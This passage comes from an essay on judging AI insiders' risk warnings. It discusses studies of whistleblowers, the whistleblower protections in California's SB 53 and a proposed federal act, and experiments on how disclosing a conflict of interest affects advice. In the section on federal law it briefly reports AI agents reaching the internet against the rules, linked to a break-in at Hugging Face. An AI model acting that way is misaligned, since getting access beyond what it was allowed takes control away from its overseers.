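Coxon told AFP that he plans to work for a non-profit, perhaps in AI safety research, although he thinks there is too little time for such research and that only political action will slow the companies. If he sells his OpenAI shares and donates the money as promised, it will go to organisations in the field he is joining. He has also become famous, which may not feel like a reward, since he says the attention surprised him and the AFP reporter found him worn out by it. Still, as a well-known campaigner, he would find it awkward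 to admit he was wrong.

The departing employees had none of these interests when they made their first statements. A careful listener can give more weight to what someone said on leaving than to what they say after two years as an advocate or investor, unless the later statement includes new evidence.

### Thirty earlier whistleblowers

For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from lists of well-known whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020, span 15 industries and include fraud, safety violations and leaks from intelligence agencies. Beri and Baker spent an hour and a half to three hours on each one, using interviews and press reports. Where information was missing, they give a range, counting every unknown case as a no for the lower figure and as a yes for the upper figure.

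| What happened or what moved them | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Moral reasons, at least in part | At least 87% |
| A grudge | At least 33% |
| Money | 27% |
| The organisation retaliated | 57–67% |
| Whistleblowing hurt their career | 43–57% |
| Whistleblowing helped their career | 17–30% |

At least ten of the 30 whistleblowers in this sample had a grudge, and Beri and Baker included only people whose disclosures had some effect on the wrongdoing. So a resentful accuser can have a real complaint. This should change how people read cases like Aschenbrenner's, since companies often dismiss accusers as disgruntled former employees. But the sample leaves out failed accusations, so it can't show how often resentful accusers are wrong. This selection also makes the 87% hard to interpret, because a list of famous whistleblowers favours sympathetic people. Beri and Baker did try to correct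 for flattering accounts, and they cite a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers that also found mostly moral motives.

The career figures somewhat support treating whistleblowing as a sacrifice, but between a sixth and a third of these people benefited from it. Erin Brockovich, who exposed pollution by a Californian utility, received $2.5 million from the settlement and became a well-known activist.

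These cases differ from the AI departures in when the employees spoke and what they spoke about. At least 77% of the whistleblowers spoke up while they still had their jobs, whereas the AI leavers mostly spoke as they left or afterward. In four out of five cases the wrongdoing was already going on, and at least 90% of the whistleblowers knew its general scope and nature. Coxon, Hinton and Christiano are warning about something that hasn't happened. The study gives good grounds for taking an employee seriously when she says that her company is falsifying safety records, but it doesn't help us judge an employee who says that the company will lose control of a machine nobody has built yet.

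### What the law protects

The most prominent American law written for AI employees is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of it, which now includes a large developer's false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. When nobody has broken a law, it protects reports of catastrophic risk only from "covered employees", who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The risk must also involve a single incident that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, a threshold that Anthropic later copied into its draft bill.

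LawAI thinks most people whose work touches on safety are probably covered, but a court could read the law more narrowly. Coxon worked on pretraining until a week before he left, so he may have been a covered employee for only about seven days. The law doesn't protect contractors, even though AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

San Francisco Public Press found that earlier drafts of the bill had covered contractors, corporate officers and board members, and that legislators narrowed the definition in a few days at the start of September 2025. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the change. He said that if too many people qualified, more of them would use the protection unfairly, and that the companies worried about their trade secrets. This is the company's side of the argument from the table of 100 leavers, that when speaking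 out carries little risk, people do it for bad reasons as well as good ones.

The newspaper's further claim that protection mostly begins only after someone has been hurt seems too strong. On LawAI's reading, an employee who learns that her company has lied about its safety tests can report it before any harm occurs, and a covered employee can report a foreseeable catastrophe. The claim is fairer for dangers that fall below the threshold and break no law. The state can fine a company only up to $10,000 for retaliating, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of the act, though the employee can also sue for damages. According to the newspaper, the law also doesn't mention the kind of threat to equity that Kokotajlo faced.

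Out of Control's *More on SB 53* objects from the other direction, warning that the whistleblower provisions have "serious side-effects". It traces the popularity of such provisions to the founding myths of the AI companies, which have always seen their own work as potentially catastrophic.

Federal law gives private employees no general protection for warning about a danger that is still legal. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate this with the break-in at Hugging Face. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen it and told a government agency, it is unclear whether the law would have protected her from dismissal. The example is realistic because one OpenAI team had noticed agents getting onto the internet against the rules in late May.

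Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would fill that gap. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Grassley also tried to pass the act in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), and it offers whistleblowers no financial reward.

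Beri and Baker would add a reward for informants, modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays them 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. They would set the share higher for AI because the careers at stake are so lucrative. An accusation is more credible when the accuser loses money by making it, but a reward would pay people to accuse. That matters less if somebody competent checks the accusations. The commission received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people.

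Such protection would probably do little for public debate in the short run. SB 53 protects a covered employee who goes to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to act. It doesn't cover a post on X like Coxon's. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless a company has broken the law. A well-founded warning about a legal but dangerous model could therefore sit unused in a government file.

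## How listeners weigh a speaker who has an interest

Whether an insider's warning helps depends partly on the people who hear it. A listener could use the likelihood ratio to decide how much to change their belief, but few people calculate one while watching an interview. Psychologists and economists have studied how people judge speakers who have an interest, mostly in experiments about money.

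### The jars of coins

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested what happens when an adviser's conflict of interest is disclosed. Hagendorff and Meding relied on this research when they warned that disclosure can backfire. Cain reports the full results in his doctoral thesis, which has the same title.

The researchers recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and assigned each to be an adviser or an estimator. Estimators saw a jar of coins for about ten seconds from about three feet away and had to guess the coins' value. Advisers could examine the jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value, and the experimenter shuffled the suggestions and gave one to each estimator. The students did this for six jars.

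Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses, up to $5 for coming within 50 cents. In one group, advisers earned money on the same scale, so both sides wanted the right answer. In the other two groups, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 if the guess was more than $5 over. Estimators in only one of these two groups were told about this, in a note in large bold type under the suggestion.

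| Average over six jars worth $18.16 on average | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from a high guess, not disclosed | Adviser gains from a high guess, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
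| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate more. They inflated their private estimates by $3.32 when the estimators didn't know about the conflict, and by $7.10 when they did. Cain suggests two motives. An adviser who expects a listener to discount his advice may exaggerate to make up for it, and he may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports follow-up experiments on both motives.

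The estimators became more sceptical, and their guesses moved about $2.50 further from the advice. But the advice had risen by $4, so they ended up worse off than if nobody had told them about the conflict of interest.

Their average guess of $18.14 was almost exactly right, but this was because students tended to underestimate the jars and inflated advice pushed the average towards the truth. The individual guesses were still far off, some too high and others too low. Estimators who learn that their advice is biased have to fall back on their own brief look at the jar or guess how dishonest the adviser is, so their estimates vary.

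The increases in exaggeration and error were statistically significant. The fall in the estimators' earnings narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052), and their extra discounting could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). Another weakness, this one in the design, is that the students tended to underestimate the jars' value, so a hidden conflict of interest did the estimators no measurable harm.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people, using four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, so an adviser could lose the estimator's trust. Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested about $204,000. Those with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand suggested $255,394. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly more after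 a disclosure, which tended to make their guesses more accurate. Even so, Cain reports that disclosure affected earnings much as it had with the coins.

### From coins to catastrophe

Most AI executives resemble the advisers whose interest was disclosed, since anyone can look up Dario Amodei's shareholding. A researcher who expects the public to dismiss his warning as marketing has a reason to word it more strongly, even if he is sincerely afraid. But the students were anonymous and could exaggerate without damaging their reputations, while Amodei's reputation could suffer if his forecasts prove wrong.

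The disclosure in the experiment was also more helpful than most real ones, such as "I own shares in Anthropic", because it told estimators which way the adviser wanted to push them.

In another experiment described in the thesis, Cain and Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer 50% too high or too low. They told some students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted an artificially high or low answer. Others read that it was random, or got a vague warning modelled on the small print of brokerage firms. The students' answers followed the suggested numbers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

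Psychologists call this effect anchoring. Cain also cites a mock trial in which the plaintiff asked some jurors for $15 million to $50 million and others for $50 million to $150 million. The median awards were $15 million and $50 million, respectively, although the judge had told the jurors that the lawyers' recommendations were not evidence.

A listener who has heard Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" may find it hard to settle on 0.1%, even after deciding to ignore him. Anchoring can also pull estimates down, which may explain why people in the experiment that AI Impacts cites gave far lower estimates of extinction risk after seeing examples of rare events.

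People are also more lenient towards experts they feel they know. According to research that Cain cites, many patients accept that conflicts of interest can sway doctors in general, but few can imagine them swaying their own doctor. Someone who distrusts AI companies might similarly make an exception for the researcher whose podcast he listens to every week.

Not every experiment has found that disclosure does harm. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that feedback, sanctions or professional norms reduce the damage in some experiments, but argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own finding. If he and Banker are right, disclosure should do little to help listeners judge AI insiders, most of whom probably believe what they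 say.

In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a version of the coin experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. A reputation for accuracy helps only if listeners find out the true value. An AI executive can earn one by forecasting how well next year's models will write code, but nobody can check a forecast of extinction in the same way. Feedback may not help much in the short run either. In the first coin experiment, estimators learned the true values during the last three rounds and did no better than before, though three rounds is very little practice.

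### Speaking against one's own interest

Listeners seem to notice when someone argues against his own interest. A chapter on persuasion in Rozenberg Quarterly describes a 1966 experiment by the psychologists Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, in which a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive. The usual explanation is that people expect a speaker to take the side that benefits him. If he does, they can't tell whether he believes what he is saying or only wants the benefit. If he takes the other side, self-interest can't explain his position, so they trust him and his argument more.

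A criminal would obviously be better off with fewer police, but a chief executive could gain or lose by warning about his own product. Listeners will tend to take such a warning as a confession if they think fear drives customers away, and as advertising if they think it attracts investors. People who read Hubinger's post as a blunder and people who read it as marketing may have disagreed mainly about whether fear hurts or helps the company. The experiment suggests that a chief executive's warning will be most persuasive to people who haven't considered how he could profit from it, whether or not he does.

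A company can also use the trust it gains by warning people. Cain cites research suggesting that managers who forecast poor earnings seem more credible afterwards, at least for a while. Similarly, a listener who respects a company for admitting that AI might end civilisation may more readily believe its claim that its current chatbot is safe. He would do better to judge each claim separately. Hubinger's forecast of catastrophe, for example, gives no reason to believe his assurance about present models. His admission that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence is more like the criminal's argument, because it is hard to see what Anthropic gains from it.

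It is hard to tell how much the insiders' warnings changed public opinion in 2026. The break-in at Hugging Face, the employees' petition and Jacob Coxon's resignation all happened within about two months, so any rise in concern could be a reaction to the events rather than to the people describing them. The huge audience for Coxon's post doesn't show that it persuaded them, since people also read things they don't believe.

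An experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's could test this by showing people the same warning attributed to a chief executive, a former employee or a professor, then asking how worried they are and how much they trust the speaker. Researchers would need to ask both questions because a warning can make people both more afraid of AI and less trusting of the company.

### Undisclosed interests in writing on AI policy

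Listeners can't discount an interest they don't know about. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* criticised *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) because five of that article's seventeen authors hid their industry ties. The article argued that policymakers should have strong evidence of a risk before committing to strong measures. The five were Meta's vice president of AI research and four co-founders of companies that work on AI or data (World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks, Anyscale and :probabl).

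In October 2024 a note was added to the article saying that several authors had affiliations besides the universities listed, and that the article expressed only their personal views. *Pitfalls* records no other response. The note doesn't identify the authors with company ties or name the companies, and a legislator would need to know both.

The ties could have biased the article in the expected direction, since demanding more evidence usually delays regulation. But twelve other people signed the same argument, and *Pitfalls* lists no such ties for them. *Pitfalls* is itself a critique by researchers who want governments to act sooner. Readers can judge the argument for strong evidence on its merits, but an official who took the article as the view of seventeen university scientists would have overestimated its independence.

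Undisclosed ties are probably common in AI research too. Hagendorff and Meding found almost no conflict-of-interest statements, but that exaggerates the problem, because 15% to 20% of papers written entirely by academics mentioned a company in their acknowledgements. A professor who thanks Google for a grant has disclosed it, even without using the words "conflict of interest". However, Hagendorff and Meding's method couldn't detect a researcher who works for both a university and a company but lists only the university, as happened in the policy article.

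In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe the field's norms for disclosing industry funding as lenient. They also identify kinds of influence that even perfect disclosure wouldn't reveal. In one, which they call industrial selection, a company funds scientists who already hold convenient views and leaves them alone. The scientists can truthfully say that the money didn't affect their conclusions, but it helps their careers and makes their opinions more prominent than they would otherwise have been.

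A company's own researchers can also choose methods that favour it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare Meta's studies of its platforms. A study of benefits to users' well-being counted a result as significant if p was below 0.1. Research on possible harms to the 2020 election, which Meta did with outside academics, corrected for the number of outcomes tested. One result was a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who stopped using the platform, with a p-value of 0.015 before the correction and 0.076 after it. The researchers judged it not significant, but both values would have been significant under the rule used in the well-being study. Correcting for many tests is good practice, and the researchers may simply have been careful. But a reader who knows only that an author works for Meta can't tell that the company's studies used different standards.

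### What an insider could disclose

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the American business channels CNBC and CNNfn began to require stock analysts to declare their conflicts when they gave advice on air. Broadcasters could ask AI researchers to do the same.

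For disclosure to work, Cain argues, listeners must be able to estimate how much the interest has influenced the speaker and then correct for it. The disclosure also mustn't do any harm that they fail to correct. Simply declaring a shareholding doesn't help much with any of this. A more useful statement from an insider would cover these points:

1. **Money and dates.** Roughly how much the speaker's shares are worth, when he can sell them, and whether he has promised to give any away. Former employees should include shares in earlier employers, such as Coxon's in OpenAI.
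2. **Direction.** What the speaker or his employer would gain or lose if people believed him. An executive who calls for compulsory evaluators could say what they would cost his company, and whether smaller rivals would have to pay too.
3. **Sources.** Which claims come from the speaker's own work, which from colleagues and which from published reports.
4. **Restrictions.** Whether anyone at the company approved the statement, and which contracts limit what he can say. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, technology companies generally bind their scientists with non-disclosure agreements and require approval before they publish.
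5. **Earlier views.** What the speaker thought before he joined the company, and what has changed his mind since.

The first two points help a listener judge how suspicious to be, but that kind of warning wasn't enough in the coin experiment. Sources and earlier views are more useful because other people can check them. If Hubinger had said which internal results raised his estimate and what the estimate was a year earlier, a listener could have asked an embedded evaluator about those results instead of guessing how much to discount the estimate because of his shares.

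METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in is a good example of specific disclosure. Its investigators admitted that METR's need for good relations with AI companies had affected some of their decisions, so readers know to look for criticism that is too mild. Mary Phuong is equally honest when she invites people to be suspicious of her, but she doesn't say whether her salary is more likely to make her exaggerate the danger or play it down.

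A journal or conference that wants such statements would need to word its rule carefully. Cain found that people required to disclose a conflict may avoid the conditions that trigger the requirement, even when this is costly. An author who has to list "an affiliation" can name his university and leave out the company he founded. A rule that asked for every source of income or shares above a fixed amount would be harder to get around.
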